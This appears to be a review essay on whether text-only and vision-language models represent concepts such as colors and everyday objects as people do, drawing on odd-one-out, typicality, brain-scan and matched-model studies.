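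*Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that most words need little grounding because they get their meaning from their relations to other words, and that it is a mistake to demand more than these relations from a language model. This is plausible for "inflation" or "perpetual motion machine", but less so for "red". Most people would say that someone who knew every relation between color words but had never seen a color was missing part of what "red" means.

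Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, accepts that reference matters but argues that structure can help provide it. If the geometry of a model's vectors is similar enough to that of another language or a set of images, an algorithm such as Gromov-Wasserstein matching can align the two without being given any matching pairs. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries this way, which would be impossible if the vectors shared nothing beyond the grammar of each language. Søgaard calls this weak reference because it connects words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself.

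A few known pairs make the matching much easier. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a program had to match two new words to two new images, using only their similarities to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80 percent of the time when it knew 21 concepts and 90 percent when it knew 83, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So an octopus that had learned a lot from the cable might need to see only a few dozen things on the island before it could work out many of the others. This is a serious reply to the claim that form teaches nothing about meaning, although it doesn't show that the octopus understood "coconut" before it came ashore.

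Other philosophers think reference depends on a word's history rather than on the model's geometry. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, sets out the worry that a model that has never touched or tasted an apple can't refer to apples. As Søgaard summarizes their answer, a model can refer by belonging to the chain of speakers who pass a word along. People refer this way all the time. Most can talk about Aristotle without being able to pick him out of a crowd, and Marmor's blind students could presumably talk about red shirts.

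Mollo and Millière, in Søgaard's summary, hold that pretraining on text isn't enough for reference, but that training on human feedback can supply it, because people's judgments of the model's answers depend partly on how things are in the world. Søgaard objects that feedback would leave a model unchanged if it already gave ideal answers, so two identical models, one trained with feedback and one without, would differ in whether their words refer. But some philosophers accept such consequences. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect copy of a person created by lightning. On theories that tie meaning to history, the copy's thoughts are at first about nothing, and readers who find that absurd will side with Søgaard.

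### What a shared geometry is evidence of

Williams offers the most useful test. He argues that for a model to represent the world, it must use a correspondence between its states and the world in a way that explains why it succeeds at something. The correspondence alone is not enough, because such correspondences are everywhere. Rats have cells that respond to particular places, and the pattern of connections among these cells mirrors the layout of those places. This pattern plausibly counts as a map because, on several theories of navigation, rats use it to find short routes. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, points out that the attention mechanism in current language models computes inner products between vectors, so these models have an operation that can use distances.

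Having the operation doesn't show what the distances represent. Williams warns that a model's match with the world could be a by-product of its match with something else. The PMI derivation makes this a real concern for color, since the vectors fit word statistics directly and fit colors only because the statistics do. Chen and colleagues got the right kind of evidence for cities by changing a city's location inside the model and observing how the model's behavior changed. None of the color studies described so far has run the equivalent test, which would be to move "teal" toward red inside the model and check whether its answers about teal change to match.

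A text-only model that arranges colors as people do has therefore probably learned the relations between colors, which are a real part of the human concepts. Those relations are enough for many purposes, including drawing correct conclusions in conversation. They don't establish whether the model would apply color words to the right things if it had a camera. Landau and Keren also stress that agreement between two models doesn't establish what either one represents.

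The text results are also weak evidence that different minds arrive at the same concepts on their own, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, because people who could see color wrote the text and a model trained on it has inherited their geometry. Ramidi and Scharp raise a related concern about all such comparisons, including those with images and brain recordings. They argue that the shared structure might come from the methods that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. The pixel experiment is more independent than the text results because it used no human descriptions, but people still chose what to photograph.

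## Do models group everyday objects as people do?

A flat map is enough to show how colors resemble one another, but objects differ in more ways, including what they are for, what they are made of, how they look and where people find them. A hammer, for example, resembles a wrench for different reasons than it resembles a baseball bat. Studying these similarities therefore takes many objects and many judgments. The main source is THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects with photographs. Zheng and colleagues analyzed 1.45 million odd-one-out choices, and the dataset has since grown to about 4.7 million choices made by 12,340 people. That is still only 0.44 percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

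### From choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues' method gives each object a vector and predicts choices from the dot products. Two constraints make the vectors readable. No entry can be negative, and the fitting penalizes weights above zero:

minimize −Σ log P(choice) + λ Σ xᵢd, with every xᵢd ≥ 0

P(choice) is the probability that the vectors assign to the choice a person made, xᵢd is the weight of object i on dimension d, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so each object has weight on only a few dimensions. Because no weight is negative, sharing a dimension can only make two objects more similar. The 4.7 million human choices yield 66 dimensions, and people can name most of them by looking at the objects with the highest weights. Some dimensions are categories, such as animals or food, and others are visual, such as red.

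The vectors also show which dimension mattered most to a choice. In an invented example, a tomato has weights of 1.5 for food and 1 for red, milk has 1.5 and 0, and a lipstick has 0 and 1.5. The choice rule gives a 63 percent chance that a person picks the lipstick as the odd one out. Without the food dimension the chance drops to 15 percent, and without the red dimension it rises to 83 percent. Food therefore matters most here, but a model that ignored color would overestimate how often people pick the lipstick.

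Three objects drawn at random usually come from three different categories, so the task mostly tests how people judge similarities between categories. It provides little evidence of how they would order objects within a category, such as ten kinds of bird.

### The same triplets for GPT-3.5 and Gemini

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the human experiment with two models. They gave photographs to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a vision-language model. They gave GPT-3.5, which is text-only, each object's name with a short description from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets, and the researchers fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices.

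| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted by the system's own 66 dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Ceiling set by the system's own consistency | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object for 95–99% of full performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

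The first row measures how well 66 dimensions summarize each system's own choices, not how often the models agree with people. The overlap with human dimensions is better evidence of agreement. Du and colleagues call a correlation above 0.4 strong, but two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variance. Du and colleagues also count 38 dimensions shared by people and both models, using a looser threshold of 0.2.

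People and the models share dimensions such as animals, food, electronics and transport. People also have dimensions for white, red, black, tubular shapes and grid patterns that the models mostly lack. The models make some finer distinctions by kind. For example, GPT-3.5 has separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for livestock and wild animals. Gemini has some dimensions for shape and for crowded or stacked arrangements, but neither model has any for specific colors.

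Gemini's larger overlap with people doesn't show that training on images caused it, because the models come from different companies and only Gemini was given the photographs. Whatever its training, GPT-3.5 could not take into account that the cup in a particular photograph was red. Du and colleagues note that a language model comes closer to human judgments when it is given descriptions of the individual images. The text descriptions may also explain why GPT-3.5 did better than Gemini on categories, since dictionary definitions usually begin with an object's category.

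Du and colleagues then compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. They built a predictor for each dimension to score scenes that are not in THINGS. When they compared tables of distances one small brain region at a time, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60 percent as well as the human ones and Gemini's about 85 percent as well. When they instead fitted weights to predict the response at each point in the brain, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 90 percent as well as the human ones and Gemini's nearly 100 percent. Fitting lets a minor dimension count for more, as a linear probe does. GPT-3.5's dimensions therefore seem to contain much of the relevant information, but in different proportions than in the brain.

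### Concepts from definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, measured a text-only model's vectors instead of its answers. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who collected ratings of the senses.) Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a list of definitions paired with the words they define, followed by a new definition. They used the vector that the model computes just before producing the missing word as its representation of the concept. Using definitions avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat". With 24 example pairs, the model produced exactly the right word 89 percent of the time.

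The researchers predicted the odd one out in the human triplets from the similarities between these vectors, without fitting them to human data. The predictions were right 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing and a noise ceiling of 67.7 percent. The model therefore covered a little over half the distance from guessing to the ceiling. The older fastText word vectors reached 43.5 percent, or about 30 percent of that distance.

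Errors were most common where people had relied on color or texture. When Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the human dimensions from Llama's vectors, the results were least accurate for color, followed by texture and shape. The brain data show the same weakness. Llama's vectors predicted activity across much of the visual system, but dimensions fitted to human choices explained more of the activity in the early visual areas, which process simple image features.

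The same vectors did very well on other tests. They put 91 percent of objects in the right category. They also predicted human ratings of objects on particular features, such as how fast or how large different animals are. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature, with a median of 0.82. These ratings require distinctions within a category, so the model can capture many fine distinctions when the question specifies the feature. The odd-one-out task doesn't specify a feature, so to match human choices, the model's overall similarities have to give size, use, color and other features the same weight people do.

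### Which models agree with people most?

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines which features of a model predict its agreement with people. The researchers tested 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, on 128 THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more like a third. The researchers turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional map, rotated it to fit the human one, and calculated how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

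Instruction tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. The width of a model's internal layers and the maximum length of text it can process also predicted agreement. Larger models agreed with people more (the correlation with parameter count was 0.45), but size explained nothing further once the analysis included the other features. Training on images had no effect by itself and a slightly negative effect after adjustment, although the sample had few such models.

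Instruction tuning may increase agreement with people only because it helps models take the test. The test requires following an instruction 35,000 times, and a model without this training may answer poorly even if its internal similarities are just as human-like. Agreement did correlate with scores on an instruction-following benchmark, at 0.68. However, Studdiford and colleagues also found that the maps of instruction-tuned models placed objects of the same category closer together and different categories farther apart, which would improve coarse structure more than fine structure. The study compared existing models instead of training new ones that differed in a single feature, so its evidence is correlational.

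GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some of the 77 models did, though it is far more capable than any of them. FastText scored high for such a simple method. The 128 objects were chosen to be diverse, and the broad layout of such objects seems fairly easy to learn from word statistics.

### Newer vision-language models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are not recent models. The closest thing to an update is *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer vision-language models on photographs from 453,642 triplets that people had judged. Three Qwen3-VL models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, matched the human choice only 37 to 41 percent of the time when they had to answer immediately, and 52 to 55 percent when they reasoned in words first. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 reached 57 and 56 percent with reasoning, on a smaller sample of triplets.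 The noise ceiling was 68.7 percent.

Newer models have not changed the result much. Models that were given the photographs and reasoned about them did only slightly better than Llama 3 did with definitions. All of these are fairly small open models, and GPT-5.4's result is the only evidence of how more capable models might do.

Teaching the models people's reasons helped a little. E and colleagues deleted dimensions one at a time, as in the tomato example, to find the one that mattered most to each human choice. Another language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension, and the researchers trained the vision-language models on the explanations and choices. Agreement rose to between 56 and 59 percent. Telling a model without this training which dimension mattered lowered its agreement from 53 to 49 percent, although Du and colleagues had expected such prompts to help.

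Agreement looks much better when researchers average over many triplets. For 48 objects, E and colleagues calculated how often each pair stayed together across all possible third objects. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-VL's results correlated with the human ones at 0.73. This is compatible with the 57 percent because averaging cancels many errors on individual choices.

### Does one model have one structure?

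Qwen3-VL can look almost random or moderately human depending on whether it reasons first, which also raises the question of what exactly the researchers are measuring. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* describes a similar problem in GPT-3 and two versions of Google's FLAN. In that study, researchers mapped 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians in three ways: from lists of features, from triplet choices, and from direct ratings of pairs. They scored the agreement between maps with a squared Procrustes correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match.

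The human maps agreed at 0.96 for features and triplets, 0.84 for features and ratings, and 0.72 for triplets and ratings. They agreed this closely even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other data came from Americans about two decades later. GPT-3's features and triplets agreed at 0.72, the same as the lowest human figure. Its map from direct ratings shared less than half its variation with either of the other two. The researchers conclude that these models may have no stable "core" of concepts that all their answers draw on.

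GPT-3's features and triplets each matched the human maps well, at between 0.69 and 0.89. Most of the mismatch came from its ratings, so GPT-3 may have had difficulty using a seven-point scale rather than lacking a stable set of concepts. The human figures may exaggerate how stably people organize items within the two groups, tools and reptiles. The difference between the groups could account for much of the agreement, and the human maps from triplets and ratings showed little structure within either one.

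Du and colleagues found inconsistency between choices and vectors in newer models too. For 48 objects, they compared the similarities implied by a model's choices with the distances between its vectors. The correlation was 0.55 for the text-only Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's choices also matched human similarities much better than its vectors did (0.70 against 0.42), but the researchers took those vectors from the model's image-processing part, before its language part had processed them. Llama's choices and vectors matched human similarities about equally well (0.51 and 0.49), even though they only partly agreed with each other. A score for how human-like a model's concepts are therefore depends on the method.

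### Categories without typical members

People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, and psychologists have collected such typicality ratings since the 1970s. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized three of these early datasets, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the vectors of more than 40 language models.

They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. The groups matched the human categories far better than chance, with scores of about 0.55 at the models' best layers, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times its size. The models captured typicality less well. For most of them, the correlation between an item's typicality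 and how close its vector was to the category's vector was below 0.2, compared with the median of 0.82 that Xu and colleagues found for ratings of particular features. One reason may be that the typicality result comes from the models' input layer, before any processing.

Shani and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a difference in how people and models trade compression against detail. They score any way of dividing items X into categories C by

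L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance from an item to the center of its category)

Lower scores are better. I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. If six objects are split into three fruits and three tools, I(X; C) is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit. It is 0 if all six are in one category and 2.58 bits if each has its own. Broad categories keep this term small but group dissimilar items together, which raises the second term. β sets the weight of that second term.

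The models' clusters scored better than human categories. Shani and colleagues argue that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these preserve useful detail. The typicality result gives this some support, but the comparison of scores is less convincing. The formula favors the models' clusters from the start because k-means searches for clusters that minimize the second term, whereas human categories such as furniture weren't created to minimize distances between vectors. Human categories also have to serve purposes that the formula leaves out, such as deciding what to eat or where to put things away.

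### Appearance and meaning in vision models

Networks trained only on images have nearly the opposite problem from text-only models. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the dimension-fitting method to VGG-16, an older network trained to classify photographs. They simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices from its vectors and obtained 70 dimensions, while the same procedure applied to people's choices gave 68. The network's table of similarities correlated with the human one at 0.55.

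Raters who did not know whether each dimension came from people or a network judged the human dimensions to be mostly about meaning, and VGG-16's to be more often about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same pattern, although the bias toward appearance was smaller in CLIP, which learns from images with captions.

Some dimensions that looked the same in VGG-16 and people differed. The best-matched pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but VGG-16's "animal" dimension gave low weights to some animals and high weights to cages and mesh, presumably because the network had learned what photographs of animals tend to contain. Mahner and colleagues also deleted dimensions one at a time to see which ones drove individual choices. In many triplets, VGG-16 and people picked the same object based on different dimensions. Agreement on choices can therefore overstate agreement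 on concepts. For example, a network that groups two animals because both photographs contain wire mesh will fail to group them when the mesh is gone.

In a larger study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, looked for dimensions that vision models share. They extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 networks, using 22,248 THINGS photographs. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match in every network. The highest score was 0.54.

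The dimensions most widely shared across networks were mainly about what an object is. Raters described 80 percent of them as wholly or partly about meaning. They found only 4 percent impossible to interpret, compared with 78 percent of the least shared dimensions. No single choice of architecture, training task or dataset explained why some networks had more of the widely shared dimensions than others.

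Besides comparing the networks with each other, the researchers tested them against people. They split each network's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half and used each half to predict human odd-one-out choices. The more shared half was right 42 percent of the time and the less shared half 37 percent. The dimensions that vision models share more are thus somewhat more human-like, although 42 percent is not far above guessing. The less shared dimensions contribute just as much to each network's object similarities, so researchers cannot ignore them.

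Training can shift this balance. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a method for bringing vision models closer to human knowledge of objects, and reports that it makes them more robust and better at generalizing. Mahner and colleagues examined nine networks further trained on human similarity judgments and found that eight had moved toward the dimensions that other networks share.

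## What changes when a model is also trained on images?

Text-only models are weak on color and texture, and training on images might help. The comparisons so far, such as those of GPT-4 or Gemini with GPT-3.5, can't establish whether it does, because the models also differed in other ways, such as size, training text or later tuning.

### Matched pairs

A better comparison is between a finished text-only model and a vision-language model built from it. Developers often make vision-language models this way, attaching an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into vectors) and a connector that passes those vectors to the language model. They then train the combined model on pictures paired with text. Researchers can give both models the same written questions, and any difference must come from the extra training.

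But that extra training includes more than pictures. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* that their vision-language models had processed 225 billion to 1.4 trillion additional tokens (pieces of text or images). A model might improve from the additional text alone. Developers also differ in how much they let the language model change. Some update all of its weights, some restrict the changes to small add-on matrices (a method called LoRA), and some keep the language model unchanged and train only the parts around it.

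Training a model on images is also different from showing it an image during a test. A model answering a written question about dogs can use only what it learned in training, but a photograph of a dog gives it new information. If a model given the photograph beats a text-only model, the advantage may come only from the photograph. To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to test both models without images.

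Early comparisons of this kind had mixed results. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) describes one in which multimodal models did better than BERT on word-similarity benchmarks, but only for concrete words. In another, multimodal models did not significantly outperform their text-only variants on tasks such as physical common sense.

### Concrete questions

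*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared two text-only Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built on them. All four answered written questions from seven standard tests, covering subjects such as school science and social situations. The smaller vision model scored 77.5 percent, against 68.0 for its text-only counterpart, and the larger scored 85.5 percent, against 78.8. The vision models' advantage was widest on the most concrete questions, as measured by averaging people's concreteness ratings for the words in each question.

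This gain of nearly ten points probably comes from something other than training on images, such as later tuning or a difference in how the two models handled the prompts. *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta's announcement of the models, reports that the developers left the language model's parameters unchanged while training the image adapter, to preserve its text abilities. Without an image in the prompt, such a model should therefore answer much as the text-only version does.

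Roy and colleagues also report that words of similar concreteness sit closer together inside the vision models, with the largest effect for the most concrete words. Their figures don't support the claim that the effect is largest for concrete words. In the smaller pair of models, the average distance fell slightly more among the most abstract words (from 0.87 to 0.75) than among the most concrete (from 0.76 to 0.66). They measured these distances on a flat map made with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbors together but distorts longer distances, so modest differences mean little.

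The larger pair of models rated the concreteness of individual words, for comparison with people's ratings. The vision model's ratings were slightly closer to people's (a divergence of 9.4, compared with 10.1 for the text-only model, where lower is better). Its agreement with people also improved as words became more concrete, a statistically significant trend. The text-only model's trend was weaker and not significant, but this doesn't show that the two trends differ significantly from each other.

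### Knowing a category and using it

A gain on written questions could come from added knowledge or from better use of existing knowledge. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations for taxonomic knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is a canine, a mammal and an animal. They tested seven matched pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families.

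The researchers turned existing lists of the objects in 1,342 photographs into written descriptions. They asked models yes-or-no questions about each description, then replaced a word in the question with a broader category. If the description mentioned a dog on a surfboard, for example, the question might be whether the scene contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it also correctly answered four control questions, such as whether the scene contained any fruits. In six of the seven pairs of models, the vision-language model did better than the text-only model, even though neither saw the photograph. When the researchers removed the descriptions, most of the vision-language models did little better than chance, so they had not simply memorized the answers.

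Then the researchers asked about the categories directly, with questions like "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" In most pairs, the two models did about equally well. The researchers also compared the models' output vectors, which a model uses to choose its next word, after adjusting them to bring out hierarchical relations. Image training had left the stored geometry of categories almost unchanged, with an RSA correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 between the two models in each pair. Both models also matched WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English words, about equally well, at 0.38 to 0.43.

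The difference appeared when the models processed a question. In the Qwen2.5 pair, Qin and colleagues measured how much closer the vector for "dog" in the description was to "mammal" in the question than to a control word such as "fruit". This gap predicted correct answers better in the vision-language model than in the text-only model. They conclude that image training improves how a model uses its taxonomic knowledge, not the knowledge itself.

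It is less clear that images caused the improvement. Qin and colleagues suggest that it helps when members of a category look alike, as horses and other equines do but fish and other vertebrates do not. Using photographs from THINGS, they found that visual similarity predicted accuracy more strongly for the vision-language model (slope 0.52, standard error 0.19) than for the text-only model (slope 0.23, standard error 0.17). But the standard errors are large enough that the difference between the slopes could be due to chance. Training on images also tends to include a lot of practice answering short questions about scenes, and that practice alone might help.

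### Reading sentences

Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one that fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on sensory ratings) tested whether image training makes a model process text more as people do. They used brain scans and eye-tracking data recorded while 52 adults read 148 sentences from five articles on science and technology. The scans measured brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The models received only the sentences.

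A model's attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier word when it processes a later one. The researchers used each model's weights to predict how often readers' eyes jumped back from the later word to the earlier one, which people do when they reread or resolve an ambiguity, and to predict brain activity during those jumps. They always tested the predictions on an article left out of the fitting.

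| Pair | RSA between the two models | Predicting jumps back | Difference in whole-brain prediction | Advantage grows for more visual sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL | 0.90 | vision-language model better (p = 0.007) | −0.0006 | yes |
| DeepSeek-LLM and DeepSeek-VL | 0.81 | vision-language model better (p = 0.002) | +0.0005 | yes |
| Mistral and Idefics2 | 0.95 | no significant difference (p = 0.17) | +0.0014 | no |

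The whole-brain differences are negligible on average, but in the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, the vision-language model's relative performance improved as sentences became more visual. Wu and colleagues measured each sentence's visual strength by averaging the Lancaster vision ratings of its words. Since the vision-language model's average advantage was close to zero, it probably did slightly worse on the least visual sentences. After accounting for article and sentence length, visual strength explained only 2.0 percent of the variation between sentences for Qwen2 and 2.8 percent for DeepSeek. In a smaller Qwen2 pair, the advantage in predicting eye movements appeared again, but the trend with visual strength was not significant.

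Idefics2 showed neither benefit and also changed least from its backbone. Its developers used LoRA, while training for the other two models updated the whole language model. This suggests that image training affects how a model processes text only when it substantially changes the language model, though three pairs are too few to establish that.

### Brain responses to single concepts

Brain studies call for the same caution about what a model sees during a test. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on captions, used brain scans of 16 people thinking about 180 words, such as "bird" and "dance". The participants saw each word in six sentences and, in another condition, with six pictures. For ten models, the researchers used RSA to compare distances between the model's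 vectors with distances between the brain responses.

With sentences, the match was weak for every model, at 0.10 or less. VisualBERT matched the brain data better than BERT, the text-only model it started from. But the more recent LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2 did not match the data significantly better than the models they were built on, Llama 3 and Mistral, in either the language or the visual areas of the brain.

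When given pictures, every vision-language model scored higher than its text-only counterpart, which received only the words, and VisualBERT's correlation in the visual areas rose to 0.48. Without the pictures, the scores of VisualBERT and LLaVA dropped sharply. LLaVA fell below Llama 3 in the visual areas, so most of its apparent advantage came from the picture input. IDEFICS2's score hardly changed and stayed above Mistral's, so its advantage came from training.

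Bavaresco and colleagues also removed the part of each vision-language model's distances that its text-only counterpart could predict. For the sentence data, this did not significantly change the match with the language areas, except for IDEFICS2. They take this to mean that the models' match with those areas comes from multimodal training. If so, image training must have removed about as much of the brain-like structure LLaVA had learned from text as it added, because LLaVA's total match was no better than Llama 3's.

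### When the picture gets in the way

People can rate how concrete the word "nature" is without a picture, and seeing a picture of one forest shouldn't change their rating much. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also judge a word separately from a picture shown with it. Five vision-language models rated about 2,100 words for concreteness (from 1 to 5) and for imagery, or how easily the word brings a picture to mind (from 1 to 7). They rated each word with no image, with a blank or random-noise image, with a photograph found by searching for that word, and with one found for a different word.

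The clearest comparison is between Qwen2.5 and its vision-language counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows the typical size of their errors against human ratings (the root mean square error), so lower is better. Errors for concreteness and imagery are on different scales.

| Words | Qwen2.5, no image | Qwen2.5-VL, no image | Qwen2.5-VL, photograph found for the word | Qwen2.5-VL, photograph found for another word |
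|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Concrete | 0.77 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Low imagery | 1.39 | 1.64 | 2.34 | 1.53 |
| High imagery | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.78 |

Showing Qwen2.5-VL a photograph found for each word made its ratings less accurate for abstract and low-imagery words and more accurate for concrete and high-imagery ones. This happened because the photographs raised its ratings, which often corrected them for concrete words but made them too high for abstract ones. For "nature", which people rated 2.92 for concreteness, the model answered 3 with a blank image and 5 with a photograph.

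The title overstates the harm somewhat. With photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, all five models made larger errors in rating imagery, but four of the five made slightly smaller errors in rating concreteness. Still, even with photographs of the right thing, Qwen2.5-VL did no better overall than Qwen2.5 on either measure.

The first two columns of numbers show the effect of training, since neither model was given an image. Qwen2.5-VL did much worse than Qwen2.5 on concrete words, where we might expect image training to help most. This contradicts Roy and colleagues' finding that a vision model's ratings matched people's slightly better. The studies used different model families and different measures of agreement, so neither result safely generalizes to vision-language models in general.

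When 50 people rated 500 of the words for imagery, photographs raised their ratings too, but without the same broad loss of accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also told Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant and that it should judge only the word. This reduced errors on low-imagery words and, slightly, on abstract ones, but the original prompt worked better for concrete words, apparently because the new one led the model to discount the picture even where it had been useful.

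### Judging how things look

Pictures are essential when the task is about appearance. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked several vision-language models to rate the visual similarity of rocks from 1 to 9. The 360 photographs showed 30 types of rock and formed 64,620 pairs. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map, then rotated and rescaled the map to fit human data on the same photographs.

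The models' dimensions closely matched human ones such as lightness, grain size and shininess, with correlations of 0.93, 0.86 and 0.91 for GPT-4o. Hue, which runs from red to green, was the hardest to match. The correlation was only 0.32 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions instead of eight before aligning it, its correlation for hue rose to 0.80. GPT-4o's judgments therefore reflect hue, but hue has less weight in them than in people's. An overall correlation between similarity tables would make this difference in weight look like missing knowledge.

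The researchers also tested whether the maps could predict how people sort rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten types. A standard theory of categorization assumes that people compare a new rock i with remembered examples, and that similarity s falls with distance d on the map:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−c · dᵢⱼ)

A person is more likely to choose a type the more similar the rock is to remembered examples of that type, relative to examples of the other types. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two more constants account for guessing and for how decisively people choose.

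With GPT-4o's map, the theory explained 89.5 percent of the variance in people's choices, compared with 83.5 percent for a map made from people's own similarity ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model gives a less noisy picture of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. Adding five more human-rated features nearly closed the gap, to 92.8 percent against 92.1 percent. GPT-4o may also have recognized some of the rocks, in which case its similarity ratings would partly reflect the types people were learning to sort them into.

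Matching human dimensions is also different from predicting human choices. On average, Qwen2.5-VL matched the human dimensions slightly better than GPT-4o did, but its map explained only 75.7 percent of the variance in people's choices.

Image training alone doesn't explain these results. ResNet-50, a network trained only to classify images, had an average correlation of 0.54 with the human dimensions, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. Its correlation for hue was almost zero. But Sanders and colleagues calculated ResNet-50's similarities from separate vectors for each rock, while the vision-language models looked at both rocks together. They suggest that this direct comparison gave the vision-language models an advantage. The study tests what these models can do with pictures, but it has no text-only counterpart, so it can't show what image training adds to their concepts.

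### Asking a text-only model to see

If image training mostly helps a model use what it already knows, the right prompt might provide some of the same benefit. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave image captions to text-only Qwen3 models and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described. Each model then wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal vectors over those tokens. They used the mutual nearest-neighbor score to compare the result with the vectors that DINOv2, a network trained only on images, computed for the captioned pictures. For sound, they used captions of audio clips and compared the models with BEATs, a network trained on recordings.

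Asking the largest Qwen3 model to "see" moved its representations closer to the image network's and further from the audio network's, and asking it to "hear" did the reverse. The effect depended on the text the model wrote. When the vectors came from the prompt and caption alone, adding either cue reduced the match.

One caption described a Thai dish of fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbors included a Korean–Chinese cultural center and a species of lizard. When asked to see the dish, the model listed rice, egg and shrimp, and the caption's neighbors became other foods, as they were for the image network. The "see" prompt did not help with "MOLA map of Suess", which refers to a map of Mars. The model speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss instead.

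Wang and colleagues tested whether any visual words would improve the match. Removing sensory words from the generated text lowered it, and so did adding ten random visual words to a caption. The details therefore have to suit the scene. The model could supply such details about fried rice but did so only when prompted.

When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered questions about pictures from captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score modestly, from 64.8 to 67.1 percent. The main result also compares one model with another, so it doesn't show that Qwen3's concepts became more like people's.

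### Where image training helps

Image training helps most reliably when a model has to apply knowledge to a particular situation. Qin and colleagues' scene questions are the best example for categories, and newer evidence extends this to spatial reasoning. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that vision-language models use visual-spatial structure even when they solve spatial problems posed entirely in words. Comparisons with matched backbones showed that image training sometimes introduces this structure and sometimes strengthens what the text-only model already had. The evidence comes from interventions as well as probes.

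Image training barely changes how models arrange categories internally, and on average, models match readers' brain activity equally well with or without it. Results for concreteness ratings conflict, and Qwen2.5-VL's errors suggest that image training can do harm. Showing a model an irrelevant picture at test time does harm that is more predictable, because the picture pulls its judgments about a word toward one example of what the word names.

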